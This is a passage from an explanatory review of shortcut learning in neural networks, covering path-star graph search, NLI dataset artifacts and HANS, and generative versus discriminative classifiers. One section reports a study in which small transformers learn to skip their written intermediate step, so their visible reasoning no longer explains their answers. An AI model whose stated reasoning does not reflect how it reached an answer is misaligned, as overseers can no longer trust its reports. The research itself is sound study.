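A model that has learned to look up connections predicts the last three nodes perfectly. It can only guess the first, which adds 1 bit of loss per graph, whereas the backward search adds none. The better rule therefore has a lower loss, unlike in the cow table, where every causal story had the same loss.

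That rule is hard to find because predicting 31 requires chaining three backward lookups, and getting only two of them right is no better than guessing. If each step had ten candidate operations, 999 of the 1,000 combinations would give no useful signal. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, this search grows exponentially with the number of steps. Nodes 44 and 7 are the intermediate results of the backward lookups, so they could have guided the network to the rule, but the network has already fitted them with simpler lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

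They trained several networks on 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the accuracies for GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained language model, with the start node counted in the length:

| Graph | Guessing an arm | Standard training | First node only | Teacherless training | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
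| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Models trained the standard way did no better than guessing. Given a random first node, GPT-2 Large followed that arm to its end almost every time, except on the graphs with 20 arms. In the small example, a model might guess 5 as the first node and then continue without error to the wrong end. Mamba, which has a different architecture, failed in the same way.

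Teacherless training replaces the revealed path with dummy tokens, so the network has to predict every node from the graph alone. With this training, GPT-2 Large solved several of the graphs. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it was working backwards. But the method is unreliable. Small networks trained from scratch solved only the simplest graph or none, and *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method is inconsistent. Writing the path in reverse worked in almost every case, because each node can then be found with a single lookup.

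Training on the first node alone did not help, so the problem is hard even without the cheat. The later nodes could have helped the network solve it, but the cheat takes away that help.

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this failure from ordinary shortcut learning because it appears even on new examples from the training distribution. It also differs from the gradual accumulation of small errors as a language model writes, since here the first step is wrong and the rest follows correctly. They did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the same problem.

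### What other training objectives change

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept teacher forcing but trained the network to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, a network trained on 500,000 graphs to predict one extra token reached 100% accuracy. With standard training, accuracy stayed at 50% for every amount of data and model size they tried.

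They analysed a simplified two-layer network on arms of three nodes to find out why. While the network predicts the middle node, the extra output must predict the goal. This gives the first layer its own training signal, which teaches it to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to look up the node before the goal. In standard training, the signals for the two layers are entangled. The extra output is needed only in training, since the network still generates one token at a time.

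Multi-token prediction does more than remove the cheat. Huang and colleagues also used graphs that branch at every node, where the next node can no longer be inferred from the previous one alone. On these graphs, standard training improved with more data and larger models, likely in part because choices close to the goal require only a short search, so each graph contains easy problems as well as hard ones. Multi-token prediction was still better in most settings.

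The gains vary between tasks. On 3-SAT, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, accuracy rose from 10.4% with standard training to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

Multi-token prediction is not always enough either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on graphs with five arms of length five, even when the model predicted four tokens at once. A model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy on the same graphs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports strong results from training the network to predict its own next internal state.

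Text diffusion models can fill in the path in any order. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), they solved the task almost perfectly, but their training was unstable across random seeds. The paper attributes the instability to training on every order of filling in tokens, when only working backwards from the goal provides a reliable signal.

### Skipped steps in modular arithmetic

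If the training text includes the intermediate steps before the answer, a model can learn each one separately. It may still ignore them when it produces the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied this by training small transformers on two million chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts, and −1 becomes 96. A network can calculate the answer from the written step, which Wang and colleagues call stepwise reasoning, or directly from the prompt, which they call skip-step reasoning. To tell the two apart, they replaced the number in the written step. After changing 18 to 50, stepwise reasoning gives 31, while skip-step reasoning still gives 96.

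Both rules fit error-free chains perfectly, but the networks learned the stepwise one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, because the written step contains one operation and the prompt contains two. Here the bias favours the rule that a reader of the reasoning would want.

They then introduced errors into the training chains while keeping the final answers correct. With errors in 1% of the prompts and 10% of the written steps, a stepwise network can get about 90% of answers right and a skip-step network about 99%. The networks first learned stepwise reasoning, then went through a phase in which their predictions were close to random whenever the prompt and the written step disagreed, and ended up skipping the step. Skipping gives a lower loss here, so it is the better rule by the measure used in training, but the written reasoning no longer explains the answer.

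To study shortcuts, Wang and colleagues changed the modulus to 38 and used chains of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer. They treated the values 0, 2 and 19 for c as a shortcut feature because, they reasoned, the answer is then likely to be 0 whatever the intermediate step. On these problems, altering the written step changed the networks' predictions less than usual, and the networks more often gave a right answer after a wrong step. They concluded that the shortcut encourages networks to skip the intermediate step.

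These measurements do not establish that conclusion, because the answer depends less on the written step in such problems, even when the network uses it. If c is 0, the answer is 0 for every d, and if c is 19, it is 0 for every even d. If c is 2, the answer is 0 for only two of the 38 possible values of d, so this is hardly a shortcut. Suppose a network always calculates its answer from the written step, and we replace d at random. If the three values of c are equally common, its answer will stay the same in about 52% of the shortcut problems, compared with about 8% of all problems. A perfectly faithful network would therefore show a difference in the same direction.

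### What larger models, more data and reinforcement learning change

Larger models rely less on shortcuts in some settings and more in others. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) trained networks to predict a variable A from data that also carried traces of B, an effect of A. They mixed observational examples, in which B depended on A, with interventional examples, in which it did not. When A had a complicated but learnable boundary, larger networks relied less on B. When noise made it impossible to predict A perfectly from its own feature, larger networks relied more on B, especially if interventional examples were scarce, though this reduced accuracy by at most about 3%. When A was easy to learn, networks avoided the shortcut even with ordinary training, until about 99% of the examples were observational.

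In the arithmetic study, a five-layer network started skipping steps sooner than a three-layer one. The five-layer network went through the slower phases again when Wang and colleagues made the task harder by increasing the modulus.

Increasing model size helps surprisingly little on path-star graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the task as one that next-token training fails to learn even with enough data. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found that this claim is too strong for short arms. They trained networks to give only the first node, with a fixed arm length in each run. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned the task for arms with three nodes beyond the start, but not for arms with four, the length of Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms.

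Fine-tuning raised the limit to five nodes for the far larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached seven nodes with a few examples in the prompt and written reasoning switched off. Larger models did much better with many arms than with long arms.

The kind of training data matters more. Models fine-tuned on shorter arms could handle arms of up to eight nodes, yet models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing. This suggests that the models could learn the longer search, but not from long examples alone. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saparov and others in which small transformers learned searches of at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard problems. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward search, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

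Reinforcement learning can make a model use such written steps more often. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some training examples gave only the answer, while others wrote out the running parity after each bit. Transformers quickly learned to work through the bits in writing, but for 50 bits they could only guess when they gave the answer alone, because that requires the whole calculation in one step.

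Suppose a fraction p of the examples are long. A long answer always begins with the parity of the first bit, and a guessed short answer matches that token half the time. After that token, continuing has weight p and stopping has weight (1 − p)/2, so a model that always chooses the most probable token continues only if p is more than 1/3. In the experiments, transformers trained with a smaller share of long examples gave short answers, and their accuracy stayed at chance even after more than ten million examples.

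Reinforcement learning changes these proportions by rewarding correct answers. At p = 0.25, there is one long answer for every three short ones. If we keep only the correct answers, we keep all the long ones but only half of the short ones, so the ratio becomes 2 to 3. Retraining on these answers raises the long share to 40%, which is above the threshold, and each further round doubles the ratio again. In the experiments, accuracy rose rapidly from 50% to 100%, and the answers grew from one token to 50.

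Tsilivis and colleagues found similar behaviour when they fine-tuned Llama models on mathematics problems with a mixture of short and long solutions. Their theory assumes that long demonstrations are not exponentially rare in the training data. In the parity experiments, reinforcement learning could also fail if it started before the model had learned the long form well enough.

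## What did the first language-model studies of shortcuts show?

Manduchi and colleagues support their claim about shortcuts with two studies of natural language inference. In this task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the hypothesis as an entailment, neutral, or a contradiction. For example, if the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it must be true. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it may or may not be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

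Crowd workers for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) saw these sentences as an example. They then read captions of photographs and wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption, which produced about 570,000 labelled pairs. MultiNLI, a later collection, has about 393,000 training pairs and takes its premises from more varied sources, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations.

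### Clues in the crowd workers' sentences

Gururangan and colleagues found that the workers often wrote entailments by replacing a word with a more general one, such as "animal" for "dog". For neutral sentences they tended to add a detail or a purpose, and for contradictions they used words like "nobody", "no" and "never". "Sleeping" was also more common in contradictions, since it rules out almost any activity, and so was "cat", probably because many of the captions described dogs. Sentence length was also related to the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

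To measure how well these habits predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and pairs of adjacent words occur in them. The question can't be answered without the premise, so the classifier should do no better than one that always chooses the most common label. They then called a test example Easy if the classifier got it right and Hard if it did not, and tested three specialised networks that used both the premise and the hypothesis. The table shows results for the best of the three, DIIN.

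| System | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 34.3% | 35.4% |
| Hypothesis-only classifier | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| DIIN, all examples | 86.5% | 77.0% |
| DIIN, Easy examples | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| DIIN, Hard examples | 72.7% | 64.1% |

The workers received the label first and wrote a sentence to fit it, so a word like "nobody" is an effect of the label. It is like X₂ in the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, where an effect predicts its cause well until someone changes how the effect is produced. Predicting the label from such words fails when people who don't share the workers' habits write the hypotheses.

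Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network. On six datasets, the network beat the baseline of always choosing the most common label, scoring 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. It reached 86.6% on a dataset that other researchers had generated automatically from linguistic annotations, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that read both sentences. The largest gains relative to the baseline score were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request. The network showed no gain on the other four datasets, so the problem depends on how a dataset was made.

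These results prove that the clues exist, but it is harder to tell whether full models use them. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the networks relied heavily on the clues and that most of their success came from the Easy examples. But Easy examples account for about 72% of DIIN's correct answers, only slightly more than their 67% share of the SNLI test set. A network that had learned only the hypothesis-only rule would score 0% on the Hard examples, whereas DIIN scored 72.7%. The drop of about 21 points from Easy to Hard is consistent with some reliance on the clues, but the Hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

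### Three heuristics and the HANS test

McCoy and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by first writing down the wrong rules they suspected and then constructing sentences on which those rules fail. They named three rules, each a special case of the one before:

- Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made only of words from the premise. The rule fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
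- Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words.
- Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. The rule fails on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

Training on MultiNLI may encourage a model to adopt these shortcuts. In 2,419 of the training pairs, every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise, and 2,158 of these pairs are entailments. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those 133 by adding a second shortcut about negation, while still relying on word overlap elsewhere.

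The test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. For each heuristic, five templates produce real entailments and five produce pairs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. One of the pairs is

Premise: The senator near the lawyer danced.
Hypothesis: The lawyer danced.

All three words of the hypothesis appear consecutively in the premise, so the first two heuristics both give "entailment". The constituent heuristic does not apply, because "near the lawyer" modifies "the senator" and "the lawyer danced" is not a unit of the sentence. The senator danced, but the lawyer may or may not have, so the right answer is "not entailment". HANS merges neutral and contradiction into this label, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

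McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each of the constructions that a template needs. They then trained four models on MultiNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives a parse tree of each sentence. BERT is a transformer that its developers had pretrained on a large body of text, mainly by hiding words for it to fill in. These are the accuracies on the two halves of HANS:

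| Model | MultiNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Not entailment: overlap | Not entailment: subsequence | Not entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

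The models answered "entailment" almost every time, so nearly all their errors were on the non-entailment pairs, as the heuristics predict. A system that could not parse the sentences at all would make errors on both kinds of pairs. Crowd workers who passed some simple control questions also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and the other pairs (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

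### Data and learner as joint causes

The same BERT results show that a network can have the information it needs without using it. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctors and the lawyer above. Yet earlier work had found that BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues therefore suspected that training on MultiNLI had not taught BERT how this distinction affects inference.

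They tested this by adding 30,000 HANS-style sentence pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%. With the same architecture and training method, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI score barely changed (84.4%, compared with 84.1%). The lack of such examples was therefore a large part of the cause. The architecture also mattered. DA still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, because it ignores word order and so can't represent who visited whom. Before the new pairs were added, SPINN had also done better than DA and ESIM on two of the three heuristics after training on the same data, which suggests that its parse trees helped it use the few counterexamples in that data.

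The improvement to 100% did not extend to every template missing from the added data. In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues left out some templates, including entailed passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". BERT scored 0% on these passives. The remaining passives in the added data were all non-entailments, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to label passive sentences "not entailment". It did well on other templates it had not seen, such as those with adverbs like "certainly" and "probably".

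### From clues in the data to use by the model

Later studies edited sentences to test whether models relied on shortcuts. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples whose label a weak classifier could guess, mostly from the hypothesis alone. They then rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". It contradicted the original premise, in which the girl walks an ox through a green field, but followed from a new premise set in the Sahara.

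A model that depends only on the hypothesis cannot react to such a change. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more extensive pretraining, gave the new correct label for about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples, but for only 42% of the edits that turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger concluded that a strong hypothesis-only score is a warning sign but does not prove that a full model ignores the premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and found that models do sometimes rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

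A low hypothesis-only score can also mislead, by suggesting that a model uses the premise when it barely does. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset, collected in three rounds, on which hypothesis-only classifiers do poorly. RoBERTa trained on this dataset scored 43.3% and 43.0% on the second and third rounds with both sentences, and 42.6% and 41.5% with the hypothesis alone. Removing clues from the hypotheses had made the test difficult, but RoBERTa gained almost nothing from having the premise.

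The most direct recent test is *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026). Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o read MultiNLI examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, written as short programs. Statistical tests reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns that reliably accompany a label. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and another language model checked the label. If a classifier relies on the pattern, the probability it assigns to the associated label should fall on the rewritten examples.

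Removing high word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on how the program defined overlap. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. Across three training runs, the edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Three patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, although both networks had learned from the same examples. This supports the view that an association in the data does not always become a shortcut in the model.

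The tenth pattern is weaker evidence for that view. It pairs a word like "always" in the premise with a word like "never" in the hypothesis, and of the ten patterns it had the strongest link to a label. Neither network met the threshold for relying on it, but there were only 27 edited examples, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect.

When a sentence contained several patterns, the edit removed them all, so the measured drop is an upper bound for each one. A human reviewer found that the original label was still correct in 45 of 50 edits. A paraphrase with less overlap is also harder to recognise as an entailment, which may account for part of the 15 points.

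In Ravuru and Srivastava's HANS tests, BERT models scored between 1% and 10% on the three non-entailed parts. RoBERTa scored 81% on lexical overlap, but 30% on subsequences and 41% on constituents. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), classifiers fine-tuned on MultiNLI still labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailments. More pretraining has weakened the heuristics but not removed them, at least in networks of this size.

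### What carries over to generative models

All of these experiments tested trained classifiers. Some of the reasoning applies to a language model too, and the chain rule shows which part. Write u for the premise, h for the hypothesis and y for the label. If a model trains on text that contains the three in this order, then

log q(u, h, y) = log q(u) + log q(h | u) + log q(y | u, h).

The last term is what a classifier maximises, so a clue in h that helps a classifier predict y helps the language model by the same amount. Fine-tuning a language model to output only the label leaves just this term. When the other two terms are included, they also train the model to predict the sentences. All three terms depend on the same weights, so this may change which rule the model learns for the label.

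BERT provides a partial test of that possibility. It was pretrained largely to predict hidden words, which is close to what text generators do, and this probably gave it the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires. BERT still learned the overlap rule when it was trained on MultiNLI labels, so pretraining on text prediction does not guarantee that a network will use what it has learned. A much larger model, prompted without any MultiNLI training, might behave differently, and such models have been tested separately.

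If the label comes first in the text, the model has to predict the sentences from it. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, argued that one such objective, predicting the premise from the hypothesis and the label, "cannot be fooled by hypothesis-only features". In their toy dataset, the premise is the letter a or b, and it entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis begins with the same letter. Every entailed hypothesis in the training data also ends in an extra c. A classifier can solve the task by looking for the c, but a model that has to produce the premise can't rely on it, because the c doesn't reveal whether the premise was a or b.

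However, such a model can use another shortcut. It can copy the first letter of the hypothesis if there is a c and write the other letter if there isn't. This fits all the training data without using the label. On clean data, where the c never appears, the model would produce the wrong premise for every entailed pair. The generative objective forces the model to relate the two sentences, but the model can still use the clue instead of the label.

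Belinkov and colleagues did not train a generator, because the probability of a whole sentence was too hard to estimate. They rewrote the objective as

log p(u | h, y) = log p(y | u, h) + log p(u | h) − log p(y | h),

and treated the middle term as a constant. What remains is an ordinary classifier with a penalty for whatever the hypothesis alone reveals about the label. Their first way of estimating the penalty improved on the standard classifier on nine of twelve test sets, by less than 2 points in eight cases, and did slightly worse on the Hard part of SNLI. This gives little reason to expect that generating is safe or unsafe, and only direct comparisons of the two kinds of training can settle it.

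When models write freely, a sentence can be correct and still contain a clue to its label. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions given to the SNLI workers. A BERT classifier that saw only the models' hypotheses labelled 86% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for the workers' hypotheses. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by writing that somebody was "swimming in a pool", a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the roughly 134,000 GPT-4 hypotheses in the training set.

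These outputs were mostly correct. In a sample of 300, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the workers'. GPT-4 did the same job as the workers and, like them, created associations that a later classifier could learn as a shortcut. Some clue words, such as "There" at the start of an entailment, may come from the example in the instructions. These results are direct evidence that generators produce spurious associations, but they do not show that generators use a shortcut to decide what follows from a sentence.

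Manduchi and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the neglect of causal dependencies. This claim also needs separate evidence, because neither of the studies they cite compared a model that represents causes with one that does not. McCoy and colleagues suppressed a shortcut by adding sentences that broke the association, without changing the network or the training objective.

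## Do models trained to generate take fewer shortcuts than classifiers?

The training objective, as well as the data, may affect how much a model relies on shortcuts. Researchers can test this by using a generator as a classifier and comparing it with a discriminatively trained classifier on the same task. On several image datasets, generative classifiers rely on shortcuts much less than discriminative ones, but in some tests with text and synthetic data they rely on them more.

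### Classification by Bayes' rule

To classify an input x, a generative classifier computes p(x | y) for every label y and applies Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) · p(y′),

where the sum runs over all labels. The denominator is the same for every label, so the answer is the label with the largest value of log p(x | y) + log p(y). Many implementations leave out log p(y), which amounts to treating all labels as equally common.

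To use an autoregressive language model as a classifier, we start every training text with a special token for its label and train the model to predict the words that follow. To decide whether a comment is toxic, we run the model once with the "toxic" token in front of the comment and once with the "not toxic" token. We then choose the label whose token makes the whole comment more probable.

A diffusion model can't compute p(x | y) in one pass, but we can use its denoising error as a proxy. We add random noise to a photograph, have the network predict that noise given the label "waterbird", and measure the squared error. We then do the same for "landbird" and choose the label with the lower average error. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak) averaged over 100 noise samples per label for most of its image tests. The method is slow. *Your VAR Model is Secretly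 an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) estimated that a diffusion classifier would need almost 84 hours on one graphics processor for 5,000 images from 100 classes, while ordinary classifiers needed less than a minute.

If a generative and a discriminative classifier both fitted the training distribution perfectly, they would give the same answers, because Bayes' rule turns the exact p(x | y) into the exact p(y | x). Any difference in robustness must therefore come from how they fall short of a perfect fit, such as which features they learn from limited data.

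### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on Waterbirds, the celebrity portraits (CelebA) and three other datasets. Camelyon contains tissue images, and its test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test measures accuracy on images taken later than the training data, in the region where the classifier does worst. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and its groups depend on which demographic group a comment mentions. The generative classifiers were diffusion models for the images and a small autoregressive transformer for the comments. The table also gives the best result among the discriminative methods they tried, three of which were designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

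| Dataset | Standard training: in-distribution | Standard training: shifted or worst group | Best discriminative method: shifted or worst group | Generative: in-distribution | Generative: shifted or worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
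| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best under every shift, but its lead varied. On CelebA, a discriminative network came within half a point of it when it was trained on both hair colours equally often. On CivilComments, the same rebalancing left the discriminative network about three points behind, but the generative classifier's average accuracy was almost 11 points below that of standard training.

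The Waterbirds result is the strongest. Standard training did worse here than in the original Waterbirds study, at least partly because Li and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. But their diffusion models used a pretrained encoder to compress the images. When they replaced it with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above the 32.9% from standard training. On Camelyon, the same change raised accuracy at the new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%.

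A generative classifier also produces samples that people can inspect. In one CelebA run, Li and colleagues generated a blond person from the same starting noise at several points in training, and by the end the picture showed a man. They took this as a sign that the model was giving more probability to blond men, the rare group. But the model's class-balanced accuracy had already reached 90% when its pictures still had obvious flaws, because to classify an image correctly, the model only has to give it a higher probability under the correct label than under the other one. A model that classifies robustly may therefore still generate rare combinations poorly.

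### Whether a lasting training signal explains the gains

Li and colleagues attribute the gains to a lasting training signal, in contrast to the gradient starvation that affects discriminative classifiers. To test this, they measured the average size of the gradient per example on CivilComments, treating toxic comments about Black people as the rare group. In the discriminative model, the gradient from common examples soon fell almost to zero, while the gradient from the rare group started high and then declined. In the generative model, both groups had similar gradients, which grew slightly during training.

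These measurements do not show what the model learns from the gradient, much of which may concern words unrelated to toxicity. A second experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a lasting gradient is not enough to prevent shortcuts. They moved the label to the end of each comment, so that a network of the same size learned to predict all the words and then the label. This network also had to keep learning about the text, but its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for a network trained only on the label and 61.4% for the version with the label first. The useful part of the signal may therefore be what teaches the model how the words depend on the label.

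Model size was another possible explanation, since the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest image classifier had 26 million. But larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. On CivilComments, the standard classifier was larger than the generative one (67 million parameters versus 42 million). These results make size an unlikely explanation, although even the largest image classifier was much smaller than the diffusion model and had a different architecture.

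Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, removed most of that difference by using transformers of similar size for both approaches. They also tested an autoregressive model that splits an image into tokens and can predict them in any order. These are the results for their larger models:

| Classifier | CelebA, worst group | FMoW, worst region | Camelyon, new hospital |
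|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminative training | 35.9% | 14.0% | 53.8% |
| Diffusion | 59.6% | 27.4% | 52.5% |
| Autoregressive, fixed order | 59.4% | 18.9% | 50.1% |
| Autoregressive, averaged over random orders | 63.9% | 27.3% | 76.3% |

Generative classifiers therefore keep their advantage on CelebA and FMoW when the architectures are more closely matched. On Camelyon, the diffusion classifier was no better than standard training and close to chance, far below the 90.8% that Li and colleagues reported. They had already described their Camelyon results as noisy, and a larger diffusion model had done worse at the new hospital than a smaller one.

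### Differences between kinds of generator

The two autoregressive rows in the table show that the order of prediction matters. Sudakov and colleagues mapped which tokens favoured the correct class. The maps highlighted isolated parts of an object when they used a single order, and more of its shape when they averaged over 20 orders. Averaging also raised the random-order model's accuracy from 67.0% to 76.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 35.1% to 46.9% on artistic renditions of the same kinds of objects.

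Chen and colleagues found little extra robustness in an autoregressive model that predicts an image at increasing resolutions. On sketches of ImageNet objects, their improved version of this model scored 34.0%, while the diffusion classifier scored 53.7% and the discriminative networks scored between 43.8% and 55.2%. They suggested that the robustness of diffusion classifiers comes from learning to remove noise rather than from generative training in general.

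Sudakov and colleagues' results count against a narrow version of that explanation. Their largest random-order model, which predicts tokens instead of removing noise from an image, scored 45.9% on a broader sketch test, compared with 36.7% for a diffusion model of similar size. However, random-order prediction is closely related to diffusion models that fill in hidden tokens. Both methods train the network to predict each part of an image from many different fragments of the rest. This may discourage reliance on any one cue, but neither paper tests this directly.

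Earlier results were also mixed. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) found that its generative classifiers resisted deliberate alterations to images of handwritten digits but not to small colour photographs. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) reported at most slight gains under distribution shift.

*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) gave a more favourable result, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The image generator Imagen followed shape in 99% of its decisions, Stable Diffusion in 93% and Parti in 92%. People average 96%, whereas most discriminative networks favour texture. These generators were trained on large collections of other images, though, and Li and colleagues point out that the extra data may explain part of the effect.

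### When the shortcut predicts better than the core feature

Nothing in generative training stops a classifier from using a shortcut that predicts the label more reliably than the core feature does. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, tested such a case with coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit matched the label only 75% of the time. The colour matched the label 90% of the time in training, and this association was mostly reversed in the test.

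An ordinary classifier scored 87.8% on data like the training set and 17.8% with the colours reversed. A variational autoencoder with a classifier attached scored 89.0% and 13.2%. Yang and colleagues concluded that generative modelling alone does not prevent shortcuts.

A perfect generative classifier would also fail this test. The digit favours one label by odds of 3 to 1, and the colour favours a label by 9 to 1. When they disagree, the odds are 3 to 1 for the colour's label, so the exact p(y | x) always favours that label. The classifier would score 90% on data like the training set, but 10% if the colour agreed with the label only a tenth of the time. It would accurately reproduce an association in its data, but the user wanted a different rule.

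The experiment is therefore compatible with Li and colleagues' hypothesis that generative classifiers favour whichever feature agrees with the label most consistently. That feature is the bird in Waterbirds and the colour in this experiment.

Yang and colleagues also trained a class-conditional model, which is closer to the method of Li and colleagues, to recognise blond hair. In training, 90% of the blond portraits and none of the others had a blue patch, so the patch was again a very reliable sign of blond hair. In a test where only the portraits without blond hair had the patch, the class-conditional model scored 4.0% and the ordinary classifier 4.5%. Without any patches, the class-conditional model scored 61.2% and the ordinary classifier 90.9%, so the generative model had also learned less about hair.

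Chroma-VAE uses the generator to separate the shortcut from the rest of the image. It divides the autoencoder's hidden variables into two parts. Both parts help rebuild the image, but only the first also feeds a classifier, so the first part tends to absorb the shortcut. A new classifier then learns from the second part alone. On the coloured digits, this classifier scored 72.4% with the colours reversed, close to the 75% possible from the digit alone.

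Chroma-VAE works best when a shortcut takes little information to encode, as a colour or a small patch does. Yang and colleagues warn that a whole background may be harder to isolate. On chest X-rays from two sources, Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8%, but average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of modelling X-rays with a variational autoencoder.

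### A Gaussian example

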